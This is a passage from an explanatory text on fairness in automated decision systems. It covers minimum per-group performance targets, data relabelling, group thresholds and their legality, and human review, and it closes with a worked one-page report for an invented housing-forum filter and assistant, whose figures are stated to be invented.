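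To avoid levelling down, developers can improve results for the worst-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead of requiring equal performance. A college might require the system to find at least 60 percent of struggling students in each group. Making the system worse for international students could never help the college meet that target. The idea is convincing, but none of the trials above tested it. A developer could also meet the target by flagging nearly everyone, unless a second limit applied to false flags.

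There is stronger experimental evidence for improving the data. More training examples narrowed the gap in Chen and colleagues' income predictions. For toxicity filters, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* found that relabelling tweets with dialect in mind reduced false flags on AAE more than the automatic methods did, even though the relabelling was imperfect. But more data doesn't help if it repeats old mistakes. Amsterdam's model learned from past decisions about whom to investigate, and the city admitted that those labels were partly subjective.

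Separate thresholds for each group are quick to introduce and can correct a trade-off between over-flagging and under-serving, but they can't fix both errors when the scores are less accurate for one group. They also mean that two people with the same score may get different decisions because of their race or sex. American law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. Elsewhere, whether separate thresholds are legal depends on the country, the group and the decision. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination. A developer should get legal advice before using group thresholds, and can meanwhile use group data to check for a problem.

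Human review can catch a wrong flag before it does lasting harm. In Smart Check's design, one official checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. This is a serious safeguard against automatic refusal, but every stage takes time. If review delays each flagged applicant by ten days, and a system wrongly flags 20 percent of honest applicants in one group and 10 percent in another, the average delay for honest applicants is two days in the first group and one day in the second.

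Reviewers may also be biased, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers. Review is most likely to help if the agency keeps paying people while it checks, hires enough reviewers who know the relevant language or circumstances, and publishes waiting times by group. McConvey and colleagues cite research suggesting that when resources are short, expanding help can do more good than improving predictions. If so, a college might help more struggling students by hiring another adviser than by adjusting its thresholds again.

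### A filled-in report for an invented system

A useful report can fit on one page. Suppose a housing association runs an online forum for tenants, with a filter that removes abusive messages and an assistant that answers questions about repairs. The association wants to compare tenants who write in a particular dialect with all other tenants. Every number below is invented, and the brackets give 95 percent intervals.

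| Item | Dialect speakers | Other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages wrongly removed, before the latest tuning | 160 of 1,000: 16% (14–18%) | 30 of 1,000: 3% (2–4%) |
| Harmless messages wrongly removed, now | 120 of 1,000: 12% (10–14%) | 60 of 1,000: 6% (5–8%) |
| Abusive messages aimed at the group that stayed up, now | 120 of 400: 30% (26–35%) | 80 of 400: 20% (16–24%) |
| Wrong answers about repairs, excluding questions the filter blocked | 100 of 500: 20% (17–24%) | 50 of 500: 10% (8–13%) |
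| Median time to restore a wrongly removed message | 30 hours | 12 hours |
| Tenants with a wrongly removed message in three months | 90 of 600: 15% | 48 of 600: 8% |
| Tenants with a wrong answer in three months | 120 of 600: 20% | 60 of 600: 10% |
| Tenants with both | 36 of 600: 6% (4–8%) | 6 of 600: 1% (0.5–2%) |
| Overlap measure H | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Below the table, the association should name the version of each system, the threshold, the test dates, and who labelled the messages. It should also say how it chose the tenants in the last four rows. This example assumes that those tenants each posted between 5 and 20 messages, so heavy use of the forum doesn't explain much of the overlap.

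The gap in wrongly removed messages between dialect speakers and other tenants fell from 13 points to 6, but this overstates the improvement for dialect speakers because 3 of the 7 points came from removing more harmless messages by other tenants. Dialect speakers still have more messages wrongly removed, see more of the abuse aimed at them stay up, and get more wrong answers about repairs. Of the 600 dialect speakers, 36 had both a wrongly removed message and a wrong answer, compared with about 18 expected if the two problems were unrelated. The association can start by asking those 36 tenants what happened.
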